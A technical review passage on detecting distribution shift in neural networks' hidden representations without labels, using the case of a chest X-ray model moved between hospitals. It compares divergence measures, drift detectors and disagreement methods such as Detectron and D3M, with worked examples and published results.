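Suppose an activation follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 on source films, N(0, 1) for short, and N(1, 4) on target films. With unlimited data, the six common measures of divergence take these values:

| Measure | No change | N(0, 1) against N(1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Fréchet distance | 0 | 2 |
| Average Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 5 |
| Squared maximum mean discrepancy | 0 | 0.16 |
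| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 0 | 1.17 |
| Accuracy of the best source-target classifier | 50% | 69.5% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap | 0 | 0.35 |

The Fréchet distance, which some meta-predictors take as an input, treats each set of vectors as a multidimensional bell curve. With mean vectors μ_s and μ_t and covariance matrices Σ_s and Σ_t, its square is

‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_s + Σ_t − 2(Σ_sΣ_t)^½),

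where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. In one dimension, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The example gives (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2.

The Fréchet distance is quick to compute and responds to changes in how activations vary together. But it misses any change that leaves the means and covariances the same. If the activation were −1 on half of the target films and 1 on the other half, its mean would still be 0 and its variance still 1, so the distance from the source would be zero.

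The Mahalanobis distance scores a single input by its distance from the nearest class of source data, measured relative to that class's own spread:

D(z) = min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Here z is the input's hidden representation, and μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of the source representations in class c. A dataset's score is the average over its inputs. In the example, with one class, the average is 1 on the source and 5 on the target. If every target film had an activation of exactly 0, the average would fall to 0, so a test that flags only high scores would miss the change.

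The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that Mahalanobis scores tend to do well when the context of the images changes and poorly when new classes appear.

### Distances between whole distributions

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two vectors are. The common Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are random source vectors and y and y′ random target vectors, then

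MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the average. With σ = 1, the example gives 0.577 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.376 = 0.16.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so given enough films it detects every change in the representations, including the one that the Fréchet distance misses. The number of films required depends on the kernel width σ. If σ is far too large, all pairs count as similar, and if it is far too small, none do. A common choice is the median distance between pairs.

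No single width may suit the whole dataset. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, give an example with nine clusters of points. The clusters have the same centres in both datasets, but their shapes differ from cluster to cluster. A Gaussian kernel treats all directions alike everywhere, so it needs many points to detect this. They propose a kernel that a neural network φ learns from the data:

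k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y).

κ is a Gaussian kernel on the learned features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs. The small constant ε ensures that the MMD is still zero only for identical distributions. Training on half of the data maximizes MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximizes the test's power. A permutation test then uses the other half. Without this split, the kernel could fit chance differences between the samples, and the test would have to retrain it for every permutation.

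Liu, Xu and colleagues tested a learned kernel on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of photographs meant to match CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images from each for training and 1,031 for testing, the learned kernel detected a difference in 74% of trials. A test based on a classifier's accuracy detected one in 45%, and a Gaussian kernel with an optimized width in 32%. These tests used the images themselves, but the same method can take a frozen network's activations as input.

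MMD compares every pair of inputs, which becomes slow for large datasets. Sliced Wasserstein distance is cheaper. It projects all vectors onto a random direction θ of length one, so that each film becomes a single number. For two samples of equal size, the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance W₁ is the average gap between their sorted values. Averaging over P random directions gives

SW = (1/P) Σ W₁(θ_p · x, θ_p · y).

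This makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but a change in only a few activations has little effect on the distance. If one of 512 activations shifts by 1 and the rest stay the same, the distance is only about 0.035. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* that random directions become more likely to miss such a change as the number of dimensions grows.

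### Classifiers and tests of single activations

A classifier can also measure divergence. It learns to tell source from target on half of the films and is tested on the rest. If the distributions are the same and both sets are equally large, its expected accuracy is 50%. With 100 held-out films, it must classify at least 59 correctly to raise an alarm at the 5% level. The classifier can be simple. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses one based on nearest neighbours and computes the p-value by permuting the labels.

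This test can detect any difference the classifier can learn, but it needs half of the data for training. Liu, Xu and colleagues prove that the distance of the classifier's accuracy from 50% is itself an MMD. Its kernel is ¼ if the classifier assigns both inputs to the source and 0 otherwise, so the test ignores how certain the classifier is.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test examines one activation at a time. If F_s(v) and F_t(v) are the shares of source and target films with an activation of at most v, the statistic is the largest gap between them:

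D = max over v of |F_s(v) − F_t(v)|.

Testing K activations separately gives K chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction requires at least one p-value below 0.05/K. With 100 films from each hospital, the gap must reach about 0.19 if the test covers one activation, and about 0.32 in at least one activation if it covers 512.

KS tests detect any change in the distribution of a single activation but miss changes in how activations vary together. Suppose two activations each follow N(0, 1) at both hospitals, but their correlation is 0.8 at A and 0 at B. Both KS gaps are zero, while the squared Fréchet distance is 0.42.

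### Failing Loudly and its reproduction

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made the founding comparison of these methods in *Failing Loudly*. They altered 10, 50 or 100% of the target images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They added noise, rotated, shifted or enlarged images, made tiny adversarial changes designed to mislead the classifier, or removed images of one class. They then varied the number of target images from 10 to 10,000 and tested at the 5% significance level.

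They also varied how they reduced each image to a few numbers. One method used the trained classifier's softmax outputs. Another used an autoencoder, a network designed to compress and reconstruct images, which they tried both trained and untrained. The table shows the percentage of shifts detected, averaged over the kinds of shift. MMD was too slow to run on 10,000 images.

| Reduction and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
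|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| PCA, KS | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Softmax outputs, MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |
| Source-target classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

KS tests on the softmax outputs worked best overall, possibly because there are only ten outputs, so the Bonferroni correction is mild. This supports using the trained classifier to summarize images, but Rabanser and colleagues did not test the classifier's hidden representations, so the result provides little evidence about intermediate layers.

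The kind and extent of the shift mattered more than the method. KS tests on softmax outputs detected strong image distortions in 97% of trials with 1,000 images, but weak noise in only 10%, even with 10,000 images. Removing images of one class was also hard to detect, with a detection rate of 40% at 1,000 images. With samples of 100 images, the shift was detected a quarter of the time when a tenth of the target images had changed, and 64% of the time when all had changed.

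The tests also found a difference that already existed between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers had assumed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

In 2026, Pullu and colleagues reproduced part of this benchmark, covering KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. For these three methods, their detection rates differed from the originals by 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points on average. They did not test softmax outputs, the best method in the original study.

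With 1,000 images, all three methods detected every combined change of images and classes on MNIST, but only about 60% of those on CIFAR-10. Both KS methods missed every adversarial change to CIFAR-10, and MMD detected 7% of them. Such changes barely alter the distribution of individual pixels.

### A test on 137.5 million rows

In their main experiment, Pullu and colleagues applied the tests to 11 columns of a Trendyol table with 137.5 million rows, rather than to hidden representations. They left the features unchanged and altered an artificial label column, which they included in the comparison. The experiment was therefore not label-free in the sense used here, but it shows how the methods behave on a large dataset.

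Random Fourier features made MMD fast enough by replacing the comparison of all pairs of rows with a comparison of two averages. Each row becomes a vector of 200 random sinusoidal functions of its values, and the squared distance between the average source vector and the average target vector approximates MMD². Computation time then grows in proportion to the number of rows instead of its square.

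They divided the table into 50 consecutive windows. When the change affected between 5% and 10% of labels overall, this version of MMD raised an alarm in 80.4% of the changed windows and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. Sliced Wasserstein distance detected 82.7% of the changed windows, but raised an alarm in about 10% of the unchanged ones because its threshold was a fixed number. When the change affected less than 0.6% of labels, MMD detected nothing.

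KS tests raised an alarm in every window, whether or not the data had changed. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to two columns of identification numbers and to their sampling method, which took the first rows of the reference table and of each window. The identification columns differed by a KS gap of about 0.20 in every window, while the real change produced a gap of only 0.06. A hospital could make a similar mistake by comparing source films from January with target films from July, because the test would detect the season as well as any difference between the hospitals.

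### Satellite images and DriftLens

Two later comparisons tested the activations of trained networks directly. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) reports on networks trained to classify aerial and satellite photographs from one collection and applied to others. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. Almansour and Tonguz ran detectors from the free software tools Alibi-Detect and NannyML on activations from the layer before the output, using windows of 16, 32 and 64 images.

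Detection generally improved with larger windows, but some methods needed far more images than others. A Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps across the whole range instead of taking the largest, worked well with only 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, had a low detection rate with small windows. A detector's performance could also change with the network or target collection. The two tools' versions of the KS test differed in speed. Almansour and Tonguz give detection rates only for shifted windows, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%.

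Scoring images individually worked less well. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of six such methods from a third tool, PyTorch-OOD, and distinguished source images from target images with an AUC of 0.77.

*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes DriftLens, a tool that splits new data into windows and computes one Fréchet distance for each whole window and one for each predicted class within it. By default, it reduces the vectors to 150 dimensions for the whole window and 75 for each class. To set the thresholds, it draws 10,000 random windows from held-out source data, computes their distances, discards the largest 1% and uses the largest that remains.

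Separate distances for each predicted class help detect a change that affects only one class. If a class makes up a tenth of the data and one of its activations shifts by 1, the average of that activation over the whole window moves by only 0.1. In one experiment, Greco and colleagues trained a classifier on landscape pictures without the sea, then added sea pictures to the new data. The distances rose most for the predicted classes "glacier" and "mountain", and hardly at all for "forest".

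The DriftLens paper compares its method with four other tests in 17 cases involving text, images and speech. Usually, 5 to 20% of the data in a changed window had changed. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on unchanged and changed windows, so a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0. DriftLens averaged 0.82 on larger datasets, compared with 0.57 for MMD, and 0.92 on smaller ones, compared with 0.69. It was the best method in 15 of the 17 cases.

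Part of this lead may come from the thresholds rather than the Fréchet distance. All the detectors used training data as their reference, and a network may produce different activations for data it was trained on than for new data. DriftLens accounts for this difference by comparing held-out data with training data to set its thresholds. The other tests used a standard p-value threshold of 5%, without adjusting for the difference. In one image task, KS and Cramér–von Mises tests raised many false alarms, especially with larger windows.

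### Which layer to compare

Tests usually use the layer before the output, but that layer can be poor for detecting unfamiliar features of an image. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained networks to recognize fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. In one experiment, the training images showed no pacemakers or other devices, and the new ones showed pacemakers. In another, the training images came only from men and the new ones only from women. Anthony and Kamnitsas computed the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. The table gives the AUC for telling new images from familiar ones, in percent, where guessing gives 50.

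| Network and unfamiliar feature | Last hidden layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pacemaker | 57.1 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-18, sex | 55.6 | 72.2 |
| VGG16, pacemaker | 55.8 | 76.4 |
| VGG16, sex | 55.2 | 76.3 |

The best layer differed between pacemakers and sex. Artificial grey squares were easier to detect in earlier layers. Anthony and Kamnitsas could identify the best layer only because they knew which images were new, so the last column is an upper limit rather than what a hospital could expect.

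Adding up the distances from all layers doesn't fully solve this. For pacemakers in ResNet-18, the sum reached 64.5%, or 71.4% without the last hidden layer. Weights that were ideal for one kind of artefact made detection of another worse. Four separate detectors at different depths worked better than a weighted sum. Their average accuracy over new and familiar images was 71.4% for both tasks together, compared with 68.1% for the weighted sum. But the thresholds for these detectors also came from the new images.

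Other papers also found that the right layers depend on the data. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that the best combinations of layers were similar for the same source dataset but differed greatly between source datasets. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) found that in a medical model trained on images and text, the useful depth depends on the type of scan. It proposes choosing layers using only the distribution of scores on source images, which requires no examples of the shift.

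Another approach is to measure how activations change from layer to layer. *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) recorded activations at five points in a ResNet-50 that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. It used a Fourier transform to turn the activations at each point into a spectrum, which separates slow variations across the image from fast ones. The distance between spectra at consecutive points was 1.9% larger on average for wrong predictions than for right ones, and the difference was greatest in the deeper layers.

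This score applies to single inputs and measures whether a prediction is wrong, not whether a dataset has changed. A hospital could still compare the distributions of scores on source and target films. But the average distances in the two groups differ little, at 6.99 and 6.86, with a standard deviation of about 1 in each. Arunan J therefore trained another network on several kinds of features from the five points, using examples of right and wrong predictions. It reached an AUC of 90.9% and 96.2% in two training runs but only 50.0% in a third. Removing the Fourier features raised the first run's AUC from 90.9% to 95.8%, so they may contribute little to detecting errors.

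### Sample size

With too few examples, a test misses real changes. The learned kernel of Liu, Xu and colleagues detected a subtle difference between two distributions of particle-physics data in 11% of trials with 1,000 examples from each distribution, 70% with 5,000 and 100% with 10,000.

With very many films, a test detects differences too small to matter. When 512 activations are tested, the KS gap needed for an alarm is 0.32 with 100 films from each hospital and 0.003 with a million from each. A permutation test's threshold also shrinks as the samples grow. A hospital that wants to ignore small changes has to choose a minimum divergence as well as a p-value.

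Sample size also affects the divergence itself. Suppose a representation has 150 independent dimensions with a variance of 1, and the source mean is known exactly. Even without any change, the squared difference between the window mean and the source mean will average 0.15 for a window of 1,000 films and 1.5 for a window of 100. A threshold set on large windows would therefore raise false alarms on small ones. Estimating the covariance requires even more data, at least about as many films as dimensions. This is a problem for DriftLens when a rare class has only 20 or 30 films in a window.

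Films from the same patient resemble one another, so the number of films can also overstate how much independent information there is. If 100 patients have ten films each, a test that treats them as 1,000 separate cases will raise too many false alarms. A permutation test should therefore keep each patient's films together when it shuffles them.

### Class mix

Label shift changes the overall distribution of representations. Suppose an activation follows N(3, 1) on films with pneumonia and N(0, 1) on the rest, at both hospitals. If 1.2% of films at A and 34.2% at B show pneumonia, the squared Fréchet distance between the two hospitals' activation distributions is 1.45. If the hospital already expects more pneumonia and wants to detect other changes, a warning triggered by this distance is a false alarm.

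*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) presents a test for such cases, in which the user names a context that is allowed to change, such as the time of day, the scanner or the mix of known groups. The test estimates the MMD between source and target within each context and averages these estimates over the contexts that occur in the target. If the context is the time of day, a night-time batch of animal photographs may contain only wolves and owls without causing an alarm, but an owl in a daytime batch still counts as a change.

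Cobb and Van Looveren estimate the probability that a film with a given context comes from the target dataset, then reassign films with that probability. If 90% of the films from portable scanners come from hospital B, about 90% are still assigned to it after each reassignment. An ordinary permutation test would not work because it reassigns films at random, which would destroy this link between context and hospital. The method requires contexts that occur in both datasets, so it can't compare films from a scanner that hospital A never had.

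Hospital B has no labels, so the true class can't be used as the context. The predicted class can be used, but it doesn't fully remove the effect of the class mix. In the example, suppose the model predicts pneumonia when the activation exceeds 1.5. Of the films with this prediction, 15% show pneumonia at hospital A, compared with 88% at hospital B. The representations within this predicted class therefore differ between the hospitals, although those within each true class do not. The separate distances in DriftLens have the same weakness, and Greco and colleagues tested DriftLens only on windows with nearly balanced classes.

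### Repeated testing

Testing several layers and classes raises the chance of a false alarm, as testing every week does. If DriftLens monitored ten classes and the whole window, and each of the 11 distances independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of unchanged windows would trigger at least one false alarm. A Bonferroni correction would prevent this increase, but the tests would miss more real changes.

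For continuous monitoring, *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) lets users choose how many observations should pass, on average, before a false alarm, such as 100 or 5,000. After each observation, the method splits the data so far at every possible point and compares the observations before and after each split. The number of comparisons grows over time, so the alarm threshold rises too.

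When every new window is compared with the same reference sample, the results are not independent, and an unusual reference sample can cause false alarms in many windows at once. Pullu and colleagues set their MMD threshold from 29 windows without an artificial change, all compared with the same reference rows. One window's divergence was about 20 times the average, which they attribute to natural variation in customer traffic. They kept that window in the calculation, and it largely determined the threshold, which may have been too high to detect some weak changes.

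## When does a change in representations mean that the model will fail?

A divergence test measures how far hidden representations have moved, but the effect on accuracy depends on the direction they moved. Suppose each film's representation consists of two numbers, u and v, and the model predicts pneumonia when u is positive. At hospital A, u follows N(1, 1) on the half of the films that show pneumonia and N(−1, 1) on the other half. The model never uses v, which follows N(0, 1) on all films. Its accuracy is 84.1%, and its confidence is calibrated. The table shows the effect of four possible changes at hospital B.

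| Change at hospital B | Squared Fréchet distance | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| All films move 3 units along v | 9 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| All films move 1 unit along u | 1 | 85.9% | 73.9% |
| Class means move apart, to −2 and 2 | 0.68 | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Class means move together, to −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.09 | 79.6% | 69.1% |

The change with the largest distance doesn't reduce accuracy at all, while the one with the smallest distance reduces it the most. An alarm threshold of 2 would raise a false alarm for the move along v and miss both harmful changes. Another divergence would have the same problem. The best classifier would tell A's films from B's correctly 93.3% of the time after the harmless move along v, but only 62.1% after the harmful move along u.

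Unused directions are common in real networks. If a two-class network has 512 activations before the output, its answer depends on a single weighted sum of them, so changes in the other 511 directions do not affect it. Measuring the distance along u alone would remove the false alarm, but the distance would still not be a reliable guide to accuracy. The last two changes in the table both affect only u, and the one that improves accuracy has the larger distance.

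Average confidence also depends only on u, but it does better. It rises when the class means move apart and falls when they move together. But when all films move 1 unit along u, average confidence rises slightly while accuracy falls by 10 points, because the model's confidence rises on films with pneumonia and it misclassifies half of the films without it.

### Distances and confidence on ImageNet

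In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Devin Guillory and colleagues tested how well such distances predict accuracy on real images. They used 12 networks trained on ImageNet and computed the distances between activations in the layer before the output. For each measure of shift, they used synthetic shifts such as blur and noise to fit a straight line that predicts the loss of accuracy. They then tested the lines on other kinds of synthetic shift and on natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

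A separate test used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the estimation error in points.

| Measure | New synthetic shifts | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (assume no loss) | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | above 9.2 | above 47.6 |
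| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | below 7.6 | about 10 | above 47.6 |

On new synthetic shifts, the Fréchet distance did as well as DoC. On natural shifts, every distance did worse than average confidence, which needs no fitting. Classifiers trained to distinguish source data from target data did hardly better than assuming that accuracy had not changed. DoC without a fitted line had an error of 7.2 points.

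Guillory and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The distances may mainly contain information about synthetic shifts, or a line fitted to synthetic shifts may not apply to natural ones. The example with u and v shows how the second could happen. If every synthetic shift moves the films along u, a squared distance of 1 will correspond to a drop of about 10 points of accuracy on the fitted line. The line will then predict a huge drop in accuracy for the harmless move along v. Testing the line on new kinds of blur and noise would not reveal the problem if they also move the films along u.

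Changes in directions that the model does not use leave its confidence unaffected, which may be why the relation between confidence and accuracy carried over better. That relation still depended on which shifts were used to fit it. When the lines were fitted to natural shifts instead of synthetic ones, DoC's error on ImageNet-A fell from 38.9 to 29.3 points. The distances improved too but remained worse than average confidence, so the synthetic data were probably not their only problem. DoC also failed to beat average confidence for one network trained on two kinds of artificially altered images. Such training makes a network more robust to synthetic corruptions, so the accuracy it loses on them is a poorer guide to how much it will lose on other shifts.

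An error of 29 points is too large for practical use, but ImageNet-A is an extreme case. Its photographs were selected because models misclassify them, which breaks the usual relation between confidence and accuracy. The results on ordinary natural shifts matter more for a hospital. They show that a low error on held-out synthetic shifts is weak evidence that the error will be low at a new site. The same applies to meta-predictors trained and tested on sets made with the same image-altering programs. Labelled samples from earlier transfers of models between real hospitals would make a better meta-set.

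### A divergence threshold in flow cytometry

A distance can still be useful where large shifts from the source data tend to be harmful. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Flow cytometry measures the size, structure and surface markers of thousands of single cells. A classifier used these measurements to predict whether a patient's cancer had a mutation in the gene NPM1. The prediction is useful because the molecular test for the mutation can take several weeks.

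The training data came from 172 patients at Bordeaux University Hospital in 2019 and 2020. One test group consisted of 156 patients from 2013 to 2018, measured with the same protocol. The other consisted of 242 patients measured with different reagents. Legrand and colleagues summarized each patient's sample of 1,000 cells by one or more multidimensional bell curves and compared it with a summary of all the training cells. They used the Jeffreys divergence between the two densities p and q,

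J = ∫ (p(z) − q(z)) log(p(z)/q(z)) dz,

which is zero if the densities are identical. For N(0, 1) and N(1, 4), it is 1.75. The score therefore applies to a single patient, but it compares whole distributions of cells.

An alarm threshold was chosen using the labels of 20% of the test patients, then applied to the rest. Over 20 runs, it flagged 31% of patients on average. The classifier was wrong for 33% of the flagged patients and 13% of the others, so flagging caught about half of all errors.

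Nearly all of the benefit came from the patients measured with different reagents. In that group, the threshold flagged about 80% of the wrong predictions and 40% of the right ones. In the group from earlier years, it flagged fewer than 5% of either, because those patients' cells looked much like the training cells. The classifier was still wrong 16% of the time in this group, so those errors had other causes.

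The study covers one hospital, one task and one classifier. It measured divergence on the cell markers rather than on hidden representations, so it is only indirect evidence about tests on a network's layers. Setting the threshold also required labelled target patients. A hospital without them would have to set the threshold on source data. It could then choose what share of patients to flag, but it would not know how many of the flagged predictions were wrong.

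### Disagreement within an ensemble

A distance between representations doesn't account for what the labels might be. Disagreement methods instead check whether several models that all fit the source data also agree on the target data. The simplest version uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data with different random settings.

If two networks give different answers for a film, at least one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 20% of the films, their average error is at least 10%, whatever kind of shift has occurred. But networks that agree can both be wrong. Networks trained on the same data often learn the same shortcut, such as relying on the marks of a portable scanner, and make the same mistakes when that shortcut stops working. A hospital also can't tell from disagreement alone which network is wrong.

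Guillory and colleagues found that DoC estimated a single ResNet-101's accuracy better than an ensemble of similar networks estimated its own, on both natural and synthetic shifts. Applying DoC to the ensemble improved the ensemble's estimates.

### Detectron

Networks trained separately may happen to agree on the target even though the source data would have allowed other answers. Detectron, the method of Ginsberg and colleagues, searches for those other answers in three steps:

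1. Starting from the original model, train a new classifier to give the right labels on the source data and a different answer from the model's on the target inputs.
2. Do the same with a held-out source sample in place of the target, and repeat this to find the usual range of disagreement.
3. Raise an alarm if disagreement on the target is higher than in, say, 95% of the source runs.

On the source data, training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which is low when the right label gets a high probability. For a target input x to which the model f gives the answer f(x), the loss with N classes is

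−(1/(N − 1)) Σ log p_c, summed over all classes c except f(x).

This rewards the new classifier for spreading its probability over the other classes. With two classes, it reverses the label. Each target input has a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of target inputs, so together they count for less than one source example. The classifier therefore disagrees with the model only where doing so does little harm to its performance on the source data.

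Detectron would probably raise a false alarm in the example where all films move 3 units along v. A classifier that reversed the model's answers whenever v exceeded 1.5 would agree with the model on 93% of A's films and disagree on 93% of B's. The model's accuracy at B has not changed, but hospital A had hardly any films with v near 3, so the source data contain little evidence that the model is right about such films. A high rate of disagreement shows that the source data provide little support for the model's answers, but those answers may still be right.

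Ginsberg and colleagues' theorem has the same limit. It shows that the inputs must have shifted if expected disagreement is higher on the target than on the source, but not that accuracy has fallen. The claim that Detectron responds mainly to harmful shifts therefore rests on experiments.

The table gives the power of several tests, in percent, with 10, 20 and 50 target inputs. The heart disease data are patient records from different hospitals. CIFAR-10.1 is the later collection of photographs meant to match CIFAR-10, and Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from several hospitals. All three shifts lower accuracy. The last row is for D3M, a later method based on disagreement.

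| Test | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (relative version) | 11, 36, 66 | 5, 3, 4 | 16, 40, 89 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9, 12, 27 | 24, 10, 5 | 42, 62, 69 |
| Source-target classifier | 15, 51, 98 | 3, 4, 4 | 11, 59, 59 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13, 32, 64 | 33, 52, 68 | 14, 26, 82 |
| Detectron | 24, 57, 82 | 37, 54, 83 | 97, 100, 96 |
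| D3M | 38, 25, 69 | 40, 45, 74 | 89, 93, 99 |

Detectron detected the change in Camelyon17 with ten images. With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, three of the tests that compare distributions detected the shift at most 5% of the time, which is no better than their false alarm rate. The learned kernel can detect this shift, but in the experiments of Liu, Xu and colleagues it used about 2,000 images from each dataset. Detectron needs far fewer because it uses the labelled source data to learn which differences could affect the answer. A variant of Detectron that compares the entropy of the classifiers' predictions instead of their disagreement did even better.

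Detectron did much worse in a later paper, *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025), which used it as a baseline, apparently with a much smaller network. With the original weight on the target inputs, its disagreement test detected none of the shifts to CIFAR-10.1 and at most 10% of those in Camelyon17. Changing that weight raised the detection rate on Camelyon17 to 50% with 50 images. Judging by the margins of error, each setting had only about ten trials, but the gap from the published figures is too large to be chance. Detectron's power therefore seems to depend strongly on the network and its tuning.

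Saragih and colleagues also proposed a version that fine-tunes a generator of network weights instead of a single classifier. Its power was usually higher but erratic. For example, when it compared entropy on Camelyon17, it detected 100% of shifts with 10 images, 0% with 20 and 24% with 50.

### D3M

Detectron has to train new classifiers for every batch it checks. It also needs the source data each time, and privacy rules may prevent hospital B from receiving hospital A's films. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to avoid both problems.

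D3M gives the network a Bayesian last layer, which computes a bell curve of plausible logits for each input instead of a single set. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of m inputs from held-out source data.
2. For each input, draw a set of logits from its bell curve, divide them by a temperature, apply the softmax and draw a class at random from the resulting probabilities.
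3. Compute the share of the batch for which the drawn class differs from the model's answer.
4. Repeat the second and third steps K times and keep the highest disagreement rate.
5. Repeat everything for many source batches and store the highest rates.
6. When m target inputs have arrived, compute their highest rate in the same way. Raise an alarm if it is at or above the (1 − α) quantile of the stored rates.

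For example, if the highest rate is below 18% in 95% of source batches but 26% in the target batch, D3M raises an alarm at α = 5%. The hospital needs only the model and the stored rates.

In the table above, D3M has roughly the same power as Detectron, but the comparison favours D3M. It ran with a permitted false alarm rate of 10%, while the other rows match the figures that Ginsberg and colleagues published for 5%. On the paper's web page, Nguyen and colleagues say that D3M's averages include only runs that kept to the permitted rate on source data. Results also varied widely between runs. On the heart disease data with 50 patients, power averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

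Every shift in that table is harmful, so it can't show whether D3M raises false alarms on harmless ones. To test that, Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records from the GEMINI collection. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then applied it to each later half-year. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M's false alarm rate stayed low, while several distance-based tests raised many alarms on the same data. This is the best evidence here that a disagreement test can avoid false alarms when a shift is real but harmless, though it comes from one dataset and one model.

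In a second experiment, the model trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and the target data included growing numbers of patients over 85. The model's performance fell clearly, and D3M and the other tests all detected the change.

### What the D3M guarantee covers

The mathematical guarantee concerns an idealized D3M for two classes under covariate shift. It considers every classifier in a given family whose source error is below a set limit, and finds the one that disagrees most with the model. Let ε_p be the highest disagreement that such a classifier can reach on the source distribution, and ε_q the highest on the target. Nguyen and colleagues prove three results:

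- If no classifier in the set disagrees with the model more on the target than on the source, the false alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training data grow.
- If ε_q is greater than ε_p, the test detects the shift with high probability, given enough training and target data.
- If some classifier disagrees more on the target but ε_q is no greater than ε_p, power stays on the order of α however much data there is.

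The third case is more likely with a poorly trained model. A high limit on source error allows classifiers that already disagree with the model often on the source, so a rise in disagreement on the target is harder to detect.

All three results are about disagreement, and linking them to accuracy takes a further step. If the labelling rule stays the same and belongs to the set of classifiers, a fall in accuracy means that at least one classifier in the set, the rule itself, disagrees with the model more on the target data. An alarm is useful only if the reverse also holds, so that higher disagreement implies a loss of accuracy.

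Nguyen and colleagues offer a lemma for the reverse, but no shift can satisfy its conditions. They assume that the total variation distance between source and target inputs is at most κ. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give any set of inputs. The lemma also requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small source error. But the inputs on which two classifiers disagree are such a set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ. So the lemma doesn't show that an alarm means a loss of accuracy. They also note that if the family of classifiers is very flexible, most shifts count as deteriorating under their definition, as the move along v would.

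The practical version of D3M also differs from the idealized one because it draws logits separately for each input, so the drawn answers do not come from one consistent alternative model. The expected disagreement on an input is one minus the probability of the model's answer, averaged over the draws after temperature scaling. D3M is therefore close to a test for a fall in average confidence that also accounts for uncertainty in the last layer. Like other confidence measures, it can miss a shift that makes the model confidently wrong.

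### Bounding the error with a critic

An alarm does not tell a hospital how bad the loss might be. Rosenfeld and Garg use disagreement to compute an upper limit on the target error. They define the disagreement discrepancy between the model h and another classifier h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on the target − disagreement on the source.

If h′ is the true labelling rule, disagreement with it is simply the model's error. The target error therefore equals the source error plus Δ(h, true rule). The true rule is unknown, so they train a classifier, called the critic, to make Δ as large as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

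target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of held-out source and target inputs, and the first two terms are measured on them.

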